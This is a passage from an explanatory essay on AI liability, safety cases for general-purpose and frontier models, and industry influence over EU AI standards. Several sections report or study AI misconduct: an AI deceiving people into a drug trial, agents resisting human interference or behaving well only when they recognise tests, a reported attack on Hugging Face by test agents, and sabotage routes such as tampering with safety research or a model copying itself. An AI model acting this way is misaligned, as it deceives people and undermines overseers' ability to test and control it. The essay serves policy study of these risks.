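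Choi replies that strict liability makes companies use their superior knowledge only if they have it. A developer that does not know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost just pays a penalty. Weil answers that the developer can delay the release until it does know. That is a good answer when the model does more harm than good, but a developer may also delay a model whose benefits go mostly to other people. If the model in the example were worth $10 million to the public, the delay would leave society worse off. Weil expects customers to pay higher prices for valuable products, but people who benefit without buying them pay nothing.

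Sharkey makes a different argument for liability, which is that lawsuits uncover risks regulators did not foresee. The American cases only partly support this. The Tesla trial put extensive evidence before a jury, but confidential settlements can keep such evidence private.

### Proving what caused the harm

Many harms that AI can cause also occur without it. Suppose that 100 out of a million people would get an illness anyway, and that following a chatbot's advice raises the number to 140. The chatbot has caused 40 illnesses, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only 40/140, or 29%. If each patient must prove from these statistics alone that the chatbot more likely than not caused their illness, all 140 lose. If the number rose to 220, the chance would be 120/220, or 55%, and all 220 could win, including the 100 who would have been ill without the chatbot.

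A court could instead award each of the 140 patients 29% of their loss, so that the developer pays for the equivalent of 40 illnesses, but courts generally do not divide damages this way. Patients may be able to prove much more with records of their own conversations than with the statistics, and the EU's disclosure rules would help them get those records. The EU's presumption of causation would help less, because patients must still show that a causal link is likely.

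Some harms leave nobody who can sue. Weil gives the example of AI systems that spread misinformation or interfere in an election.

### Several companies in one supply chain

One company may train a model, another may adapt it, and a third may build it into a medical app that a clinic uses. If the app harms a patient, each can blame the others. The clinic may have ignored instructions, and the app's maker may not be able to inspect the model. The original developer can also argue more strongly that it could not foresee the harm if someone else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour.

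Under the EU's directive, an injured patient can sue the app's manufacturer for the whole product, and also the model's developer if the model was a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide the cost between themselves. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. Component makers can also be liable under American law, as the claim against Google showed, but the rules vary by state.

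Neither system reaches every company that contributes to a risk. Weil points out that publishing a powerful model might push competitors into releasing their own too early. If a competitor's model then hurt someone, the victim could not realistically sue the company that published first.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company can lose no more than it owns. If it has $10 billion in assets and insurance, a $10 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster cost it the same, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger one. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant liable without limit, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security. Compensation for the 2011 accident has exceeded ¥10 trillion, and the company survived only with government support.

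Legislators could require AI companies to buy more insurance, but insurers would struggle to price it. If a disaster costing $100 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year, the annual premium should be at least $10 million. If the chance is 1 in 100, the premium should be at least $1 billion. Car insurers can estimate such probabilities from millions of past claims, but no such record exists for AI disasters. Insurers could also face many claims at once if their customers all depend on the same model. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability cover.

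In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear reactor operators' liability for an accident at a total of about $16 billion. Operators buy private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents up to that limit. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar cap for AI companies that obtain a federal safety certificate. Weil objects that a cap is designed to compensate victims and does little to deter companies from causing harm above the limit. A cap would also make it more important that the certificate is reliable.

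Weil proposes charging companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages for near misses. In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The harm is small enough to compensate, but it shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal. The court would add damages for the larger disaster such a system could have caused.

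The punitive damages needed for each near miss depend on how often near misses occur. If 1,000 happen for every $1 trillion disaster, damages of $1 billion each would cover the risk, and a company with $10 billion could pay them one at a time. If only ten happen, the damages would have to be $100 billion each, which the company could not pay. Both figures assume that a victim wins a case after every near miss.

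American courts might not allow such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the Tesla case, they were less than five times the compensation. If a near miss caused $1 million of injuries, punitive damages of $1 billion would be 1,000 times the compensation. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of the disaster that did not happen, a figure that insurers also lack. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may instead need to approve advanced models before release, as the FDA does with drugs.

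## Can a general-purpose AI system be shown to be safe?

If governments are to approve AI models before release, developers will need a way to show that a model is safe. Makers of boilers and eye-screening software assess the product against its intended use. The developer of a general-purpose model can't do this in the same way, because customers decide what the model is for, often after it goes on sale.

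### Systems without a specification

Some critics see this as a reason not to build such systems at all. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than any that exists. They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks. Much of the paper argues separately that the pursuit of AGI has roots in the eugenics movement, but the point about testing does not depend on that claim.

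That point applies less neatly to today's models, which exist and which anyone can test on a given task, but developers lack a list of the tasks that matter. Building only well-scoped products may not solve the problem either. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) points out that companies may now choose a general model for a narrow job instead of building a specialized one. This puts a model without a well-defined scope inside a well-defined product.

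In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, makes a related argument by comparing language models with metal rods. A manufacturer doesn't know whether a rod will be used in a car or a crane, but can rate it for a certain load, temperature range and length of time. A rod that bends under its rated load has failed. Language models have no such ratings, so Manheim argues that calling one "safe" has no clear meaning.

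Readers objected that a rod is just as strong without a standard, and that testers can recognise some dangers without defining them all. Manheim then offered a narrower claim, that nobody can call a system safe in a particular respect without some idea of what being unsafe in that respect would mean. This version is hard to dispute, but it is also easier for developers to satisfy, since they can name some respects and test for them. The rod shows that a general-purpose component can have a useful rating. But a few numbers cover most of the ways a rod can fail, and no comparable set exists for a language model.

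Bloomfield and Rushby identify more exactly where the usual methods break down. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system must do.
3. Find the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that those requirements deal with the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the specification and the safety requirements.
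8. Assemble the whole argument for safety.

Steps 6 and 7 are difficult for machine-learning systems because engineers don't know in detail how a trained model works. If the system is also general-purpose, steps 1 to 5 become difficult too, because the developer doesn't know the environment in which it will be used. The second problem may be worse, because it affects the part of the process that has gone wrong even in aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure at step 7. Investigators have traced the failures to step 5, as when Boeing's requirements for the 737 MAX did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

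### Agents that nobody can test safely

AI agents that pursue long projects on their own are even harder to specify. A bridge designer can state the traffic and wind the bridge must withstand, but someone who asks an AI agent to start a company and run it for ten years cannot write down what it should do in the sixth year, and would not need such a capable agent if they could.

Some AI safety researchers conclude that the methods of high-reliability engineering don't yet apply to AI agents, but that nothing less rigorous would be good enough. An agent may behave well in a closed test and get its first real opportunity to gain money or power only after release, when a mistake could be impossible to reverse. Engineers who build equipment for places where they can't test it, such as space, rely on understanding it well enough to predict what it will do there, but nobody understands AI models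 that well.

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing may fail for agents that plan over long periods far better than people can. If a developer trains such an agent to maximise a reward that people can withhold, the agent has an incentive to stop people from interfering. To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers may have to give it a real chance to escape, because a capable agent may notice a fake chance and behave well, according to a summary from CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley (*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, 2024). Cohen and colleagues therefore want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and to control the resources needed to build them.

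The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of this argument, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test. But the incident also revealed how the agents would behave, and Cohen and colleagues think a test is unlikely to reveal this about sufficiently capable agents. OpenAI's agents were presumably below that level. The proposal's main weakness is that regulators would need a definition of "sufficiently capable" that they could apply to an agent before anyone had built it.

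### Doing without a full specification

One reply is that developers only need to specify what must not happen. For example, they don't have to describe how an agent should run a company to forbid it from breaking into other companies' computers. But a simple monitor can enforce such a rule only if the forbidden outcome is easy to recognise, and harmful advice is often hard to recognise.

Another reply is to assess each deployment instead of the model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends that developers define an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. It argues that without one, a general model has too many applications for anyone to evaluate its risk. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly argues that rules for a generative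 model itself may be misguided, because the model's many uses share no single regulatory objective.

Assessing deployments suits a hospital or a bank that uses a model for a known purpose, but it relies on the customer to do the assessment. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) uses the example of policing to explain why customers may not. An organisation that built a narrow tool had to define the task and measure performance to build it at all. With a general-purpose model, it can start using the tool first and treat those steps as optional. Assessing deployments also does little about a chatbot open to the public for any purpose, or about a user who wants help with making a weapon and can try many products until one provides it.

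Developers could also aim to make narrow functions very reliable and build larger systems from them. Suppose a model performs a function correctly 99.99% of the time. That may be excellent for a single use, but an agent that uses the function 10,000 times during a long project has a 63% chance of at least one failure, if failures are independent. The 99.99% figure also applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

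A developer that uses all these approaches will have a list of outcomes to prevent, a description of the setting and some measurements. It must still explain how these together show that the risk is acceptable. In many industries, engineers do this with a safety case.

### How a safety case works

British nuclear operators formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the aerospace, car and defence industries now use them too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system the case covers and how people will use it. The objectives define "safe enough". The evidence includes test results and design reviews. The argument explains why this evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until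 the developer convinces them otherwise.

Developers write the argument by breaking one large claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. Suppose a group of clinics wants to use a general-purpose model to draft replies to patients' messages. About 20,000 messages a year ask about medicines, and one hazard is a reply that states the wrong dose. The clinics set an objective of no more than one such reply every two years. They add an ordinary program that compares the dose in each draft with the patient's prescription and blocks the draft if the two differ. Their case makes three claims:

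| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets the dose wrong in at most 1 in 1,000 drafts | No wrong doses in 3,000 drafts written in reply to past messages | Patients start asking different questions, or the developer updates the model |
| The program misses at most 1 in 100 wrong doses | It caught all 300 errors that testers planted | Real errors differ from planted ones |
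| No draft reaches a patient without passing through the program | A review of the software and of staff access | Staff copy drafts into emails by hand |

The first two claims use the 3/n rule. They imply that at most 20 drafts a year are wrong and that the program misses at most 1 in 100 of them. That gives at most 0.2 wrong replies a year, or one every five years, which meets the objective. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the clinics can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

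A reviewer should then look for mistakes in the argument. For example, the program may fail to recognize a dose written as "half a tablet with breakfast". If a tenth of the wrong doses take this form and the program lets them all through, patients could receive two wrong replies a year, four times the limit. The clinics could fix this by having the program block every draft about medicines unless it finds a dose that matches the prescription.

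The clinics can also use the case to monitor the system once it is in use. If the first claim is true, the program should catch no more than about 20 wrong doses in an average year. If it caught 30 in a year, the clinics should suspect that the claim was false, because a true claim would lead to that many only about 2% of the time. They would also have to repeat the tests before switching to a new version of the model.

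A full safety case would need similar reasoning for every other serious hazard, and some are harder to address. For example, if a patient describes the symptoms of a heart attack and the model drafts a reply about appointment times, checking prescription records will not reveal the mistake. The clinics do know roughly which messages to expect, unlike a developer that offers the same model to the public.

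### Safety cases for frontier models

In 2024, AI safety researchers began adapting the method to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. They concentrated on catastrophes, partly because these are easier to define than every possible misuse. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four kinds of argument:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
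- **Control:** safeguards would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it would behave well even if it had the opportunity to do harm.
- **Deference:** other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument, meant to show that a model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Experts decide which capabilities the model would need to cause such an event, and tests show that it lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for improvements that users might get from better prompts and tools, and writes a new safety case when that margin runs out. Buhl and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not say that such a case would be sufficient.

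By the 3/n rule, showing directly that the risk of a disaster is below the limit of 1 in 10 million per year would take 30 million years of operation without one, so the safety case depends on how sure the developer can be of its reasoning. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous capability, and that a model with this capability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. The risk is then 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, the chance that the tests missed the capability would have to be below 1 in 10,000, and nobody has shown that tests of AI capabilities are that reliable.

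In 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed attempt to show that a real model was safe. It examined whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's efforts to control AI. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the team had planned to argue separately that the model was incapable of serious harm, that it was trustworthy, and that it could be controlled, but found none of these arguments strong enough alone. Without monitoring, the model could already do considerable harm. The team did not think the model had hidden bad intentions, but could not rule out rare lapses. No leading AI company, including Anthropic, had all the monitoring needed to argue convincingly that it could control its model.

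The team instead listed nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as the model tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of itself. For each one, it combined several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk was low. A separate team at Anthropic and the outside evaluator METR reviewed the 60-page document. The reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

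Bowman explains that Anthropic called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached. The work took about six months, and Anthropic published the report months after releasing the model, so the report could not have informed the release decision. But the work did expose weaknesses, including a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes.

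### Is finding no fault enough?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of its substance. They mainly object that most AI safety cases justify a model at the moment of release. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing unacceptable and concludes that it is safe. In aviation, tests are only one part of the argument. An airliner is safe mainly because its designers made careful decisions for years beforehand, and engineers keep updating the safety case while the aircraft is in service.

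For an AI model, such a case would begin before training. Suppose the hazard is that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse such requests, restrict who may use it, and monitor conversations after release. The case would explain what each measure contributes and who has accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues also want developers to consider a new design's dangers before building it, such as whether it would hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it.

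They also criticize the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is sufficient. For example, a developer could report that a model failed 50 hacking exercises but not explain why those exercises represent what real attackers do.

This criticism is partly unfair to the earlier work. Buhl and colleagues mention that some industries write a safety case before development and keep updating it, and Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. But both papers concentrate on deployment, and Anthropic's report came even later.

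It is less clear how useful evidence from the design stage would be, because AI developers often have to test the finished model to learn what a design decision achieved. For example, a developer that filters the training data must still check whether the model can work out the missing information. The case study by Feakins and colleagues shows how to organise a safety case that covers a model's whole life, but it has placeholders such as "X%" instead of results, so it doesn't show whether anyone could complete a convincing one. Even so, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is better protected than one that merely refuses to share it, and developers can only get that protection by acting before or during training.

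### Arguing for safety or reporting risks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. Greenblatt argues that people who set out to show that a model is safe will tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. He also argues that their employer will want the case to look good, and will probably release the model even if the case is weak. He would prefer companies to publish all the important evidence about risk, including incidents and broken commitments, and to have independent experts comment on it.

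Engineers have seen the same problem. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In an official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe. He suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected this idea. They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case already collects evidence of risk throughout development.

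Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped invent structured safety cases, share some of these worries and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in this kind of work. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires the people writing a safety case to record each serious doubt about the argument as a "defeater", and either refute it or openly accept the remaining risk. In the clinics example, "the program cannot read doses written in words" would be a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how much each piece of evidence should change a reader's mind. If a dangerous model would pass a test nearly as often as a safe one, passing is weak evidence that a model is safe. They say that red teaming and random tests provide very low confidence, and that the AI companies' safety policies they examined rely on methods like these. They recommend working through all eight steps for a few representative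 uses, such as a medical or legal assistant, to find out which methods are adequate.

Greenblatt acknowledges a good argument for requiring a safety case. When evidence is scarce, this requirement leads to the conclusion that the company can't show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Requiring evidence of risk instead may lead to the conclusion that there is no compelling evidence of danger, which sounds like a reason to continue. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but doubts that a poor safety case would persuade anyone to stop them.

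The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the document's reader can refuse permission. A nuclear operator has a reason to write a good safety case because the regulator can reject a weak one. If nobody can refuse, a company loses little by publishing a weak case, and a frank account of the risks is probably more useful to everyone else. Greenblatt would accept a safety case inside a risk report if outsiders could criticise it, and Anthropic's report came close to this.

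### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case for general-purpose models. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do so. Providers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

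Under the code, a provider must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept. By the time it releases the model, it must normally have sent the Commission's AI Office a report justifying the remaining risk and describing what would invalidate that justification. The code also requires assessments during development and monitoring after release, which partly answers the objection from Feakins and colleagues. But the provider sets its own risk limits and can release the model without the AI Office's approval.

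The code also covers the provider's organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of its commitments, lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Similar arrangements are common in other safety-critical industries.

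The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

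These are substantial powers, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Anthropic's report on one kind of risk from one model took six months and required information from hundreds of people. A unit of 36 could not check many reports in that depth. The unit also depends on companies to tell it what has happened. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

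California and New York require large AI developers to disclose how they manage risks, but a company can release a model in either state without convincing any official that it is safe. Under a California law in force since January 2026, large developers of frontier models must publish their safety policies and follow them. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

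Some members of Congress want to change this. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and two other proposals would let the government block dangerous ones, the AI policy publication Transformer reported in December 2026. None has become law. Government approval would deal with Greenblatt's worry that nothing happens when a safety case fails. But the agency would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and safety engineers and AI researchers have not agreed on that. Without an agreed standard, officials could approve models simply because nobody had found a serious fault in the time available.

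## Whose expertise should set the safety rules?

An official deciding whether to approve an AI model would need experts to explain what its test results prove. Judges need the same help when a claimant and a developer disagree about whether a safer design was possible. They usually can't check the experts' answers, so they have to rely on the experts' judgement. People have epistemic authority when others who can't check their judgement accept it as knowledge. Boiler inspectors needed little of it, because anyone could see whether a boiler leaked during a water test. AI regulators have to grant experts much more, so it matters whom they trust and on which questions.

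### Physicists and sheep farmers

In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman (2026) describes what happened when a government listened to only one kind of expert. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. In June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there and, on the advice of physicists, said the ban would last three weeks. The physicists relied on studies of alkaline clay, which soon binds caesium so that grass cannot absorb it. But in Cumbria's wet, acid peat the caesium kept circulating, and the last restrictions on farms there did not end until 2012.

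The farmers knew things that the physicists did not. They warned that fencing in sheep used to roaming would ruin the government's experiments, and they knew they could not simply move their flocks to less contaminated land further down, as the experts recommended. But the biggest mistake was about soil chemistry. A soil scientist could presumably have caught it, and no farmer could have measured the caesium without help. The case therefore supports consulting more kinds of expert more strongly than it supports putting local experience above science. Waldman likewise considers physics necessary but insufficient, and doubts that a computer science degree should give anyone priority in making AI policy.

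### What each group knows

At least five groups have a reasonable claim to advise on AI safety:

| Group | What its members know | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| System-safety engineers | How accidents happen, and how to turn hazards into requirements and evidence | Settled methods for trained models |
| AI developers | How a model was built, how it fails in private tests and how customers use it | Independence, and experience of the places where people use it |
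| Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend | How a model could pursue other goals or behave differently during tests | A long record of showing which methods prevent accidents |
| Scholars of social harm | How automated decisions affect different groups, and how institutions misuse them | Access to the models and companies' data |
| Affected people | What happens in practice, and what a mistake costs them | Technical information, time and money |

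Many problems require expertise from several of these groups. When clinics use a language model to draft replies to patients, the developer may know which questions the model tends to get wrong, and a safety engineer can design a program to check the doses in the drafts. But a nurse may be the only one who knows that staff bypass the program when it is slow.

### Have AI companies weakened the meaning of safety?

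Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over decisions that belong to the public. They write mainly about military AI, but expect weak military standards to influence civilian ones.

The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr distinguished between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. In his view, technical experts should estimate how many people a technology might kill, and democratic institutions should decide how much of that risk the public will bear. He considered it a sign of an autocratic society if technical experts did both.

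According to Khlaaf and West, American institutions set limits for nuclear power and other dangerous technologies through broad public deliberation, even during the Cold War. No comparable process has set limits for AI, so companies have chosen their own and used a supposed arms race with China and speculative dangers from future AI to justify lower standards.

Khlaaf and West say AI companies practice "safety revisionism" by keeping the terms of safety engineering but changing their meaning. Safety engineers use "safety" to mean preventing a system from causing harm in a particular setting, while AI companies often use it to mean alignment or limits on what a model can do. But a perfectly aligned system can still be dangerous. For example, a navigation assistant told to find the shortest route might send an ambulance down a flooded road.

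They make similar complaints about other terms. A safety case should show that a system meets an existing limit, but Google DeepMind's safety framework describes using one to set a target. In computer security, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. AI companies' red teams look for harmful answers, often without specifying where people will use the model.

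The new terms also lack numerical limits. A safety function at SIL 3 may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A company that says its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" has given no probability and may not have defined a catastrophe. Khlaaf and West fear that officials will recognise the engineering terms, assume that the usual limits apply, and approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They want governments to bring together legislators, judges and civil society to set limits, including how many deaths society would accept.

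The criticism does not fit all AI safety research. Buhl and colleagues, for example, based their sketch of a safety case on a limit of 1 in 10 million per year. The history is also less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest. Starr personally recommended a numerical limit for nuclear power, and engineers on a private standards committee defined the SIL grades. Still, nuclear operators must satisfy a regulator, while AI developers can mostly choose their own limits.

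### Systems that respond to being tested

AI safety researchers can reply that traditional engineers have no established method for systems that pursue goals or notice when someone is testing them. Unlike a boiler, an AI agent might behave better during an inspection than in normal use.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It would have a 74% chance of completing 300 test tasks without a failure, compared with 5% for a system that failed 1% of the time in tests and real tasks alike. To find the problem, testers would have to make the tests harder to recognise or look inside the model for signs of it. Alignment researchers study such methods, but IEC 61508 does not contain them.

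Goals also make the risk of failure harder to calculate. Multiplying the failure rates of two barriers gives the chance that both fail only if they fail independently, and an agent with the goal of getting past both may keep looking for a weakness in each.

In April 2025, Khlaaf and West dismissed many concerns about autonomous AI as speculative and pointed out that misuse of technology is an old problem. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that at least some of the dangers of autonomous AI are real. But traditional expertise was still relevant to that incident, because security engineers have long designed barriers against people who look for weaknesses, and keeping dangerous software inside a test environment is part of their job.

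The two arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of authority. Alignment researchers may be the best people to ask whether an agent is hiding its behaviour, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how many deaths are acceptable. And a democratically chosen limit would be hard to enforce if engineers could not tell whether an agent met it.

### Knowledge that stays inside companies

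AI developers know about failures they have never published, which gives them an advantage when regulators write the rules. If a company has seen its agents evade a safeguard, for example, outsiders may not know to ask for a stronger one.

Developers also have more material to offer. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explains in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and set the terms of the discussion. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less it costs the company to comply. A company's policy can shape the standard without bad faith, because a committee short of time will tend to start from whatever text it has.

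The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models raised similar concerns. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that model providers had dedicated workshops with the independent experts who chaired the drafting, and that other groups could not attend. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the campaign group's later claim that large technology companies had pressed the Commission to weaken the code. The drafters had a good reason to question developers separately, since only developers could answer some of the questions, but outsiders then had no chance to challenge the answers.

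One way governments can reduce this advantage is to set up a public institute that tests models, as Britain has done with its AI Security Institute. Officials then have their own evidence to compare with a company's. Khlaaf and West object that such institutes test general capabilities, which shows little about whether a model is safe for a particular job. An institute could also test specific uses, but it would need access to models and to records of how people use them.

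Another option is secondment, in which a company's engineer works for a regulator for a year or two. The engineer may know which internal records to ask for, but someone who expects to return to the company has a reason not to upset it. The Boeing employees who represented the FAA had a similar conflict. Sending officials to work inside AI companies avoids that conflict, though the officials may come to share the company's outlook or hope for a job there.

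Governments can also require companies to disclose their test results and incidents, but this works only if officials can understand the documents and notice what is missing. A public testing institute would help them do both, so disclosure requirements and public testing are more useful together than alone.

### Who writes the EU's AI standards?

It can be hard to find out whose expertise shapes a rule. CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, in 2021. They do not publish a list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

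Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources, and found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

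The list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who is missing from the list.

The European Commission has given two different accounts of the balance between industry and other experts. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", which it considered natural for highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a 2025 questionnaire whose results are on a platform that requires a login.

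The membership may have changed, the people who answered may not have been typical, or the questionnaire may have counted some consultants as independents. Counting all 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list as independents would lower industry's share from 55% to 38%. Consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which way of counting is fairer.

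Companies also gain influence in ways that a count of members misses. National delegations vote on the drafts, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. The trade union, consumer, environmental and small-business organisations that receive EU funding to take part have no vote.

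A few committee members may handle most of the standards work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people there kept track of the standards and at most five wrote them. Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is better evidence of how companies can gain influence than of how often they succeed.

The largest companies lost at least one important dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that big technology firms pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. The editor of that standard worked for Microsoft and was also editing the European one. But the international standard's definition of risk could have let a company weigh people's rights against its own profits. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 produced EN 18286 instead. The working group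 responsible has a leader from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms. However, the dispute delayed the start of work on EN 18286 by more than a year, and a smaller organisation may struggle to sustain many disputes that long.

### What the Ombudsman decided

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and release the minutes of meetings. It also asked for rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

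The European Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude companies that sell AI, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. The need for that knowledge is a good reason to let these companies' engineers take part, but it does not justify keeping their employers secret.

The Commission also said that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. The only affiliation its officials can see for each expert is the national standards body that appointed them, so the Commission can't use the membership list to check whether a few companies dominate the work.

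It does have other controls. Seven officials are registered as observers on the committee but do not draft the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

In the decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission because she accepted that it had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

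The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not show that JTC 21 itself is balanced. It also does not settle how much the public is entitled to see. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. But the court did not decide whether that interest extends to minutes and participant lists, according to an April 2026 letter from the European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

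### Who should choose an acceptable error rate?

Safety standards involve value judgements, such as what error rate is acceptable, as well as technical questions, such as how many cases a tester needs to estimate the error rate. Who sits on the committee therefore matters more than it would if standards were purely technical.

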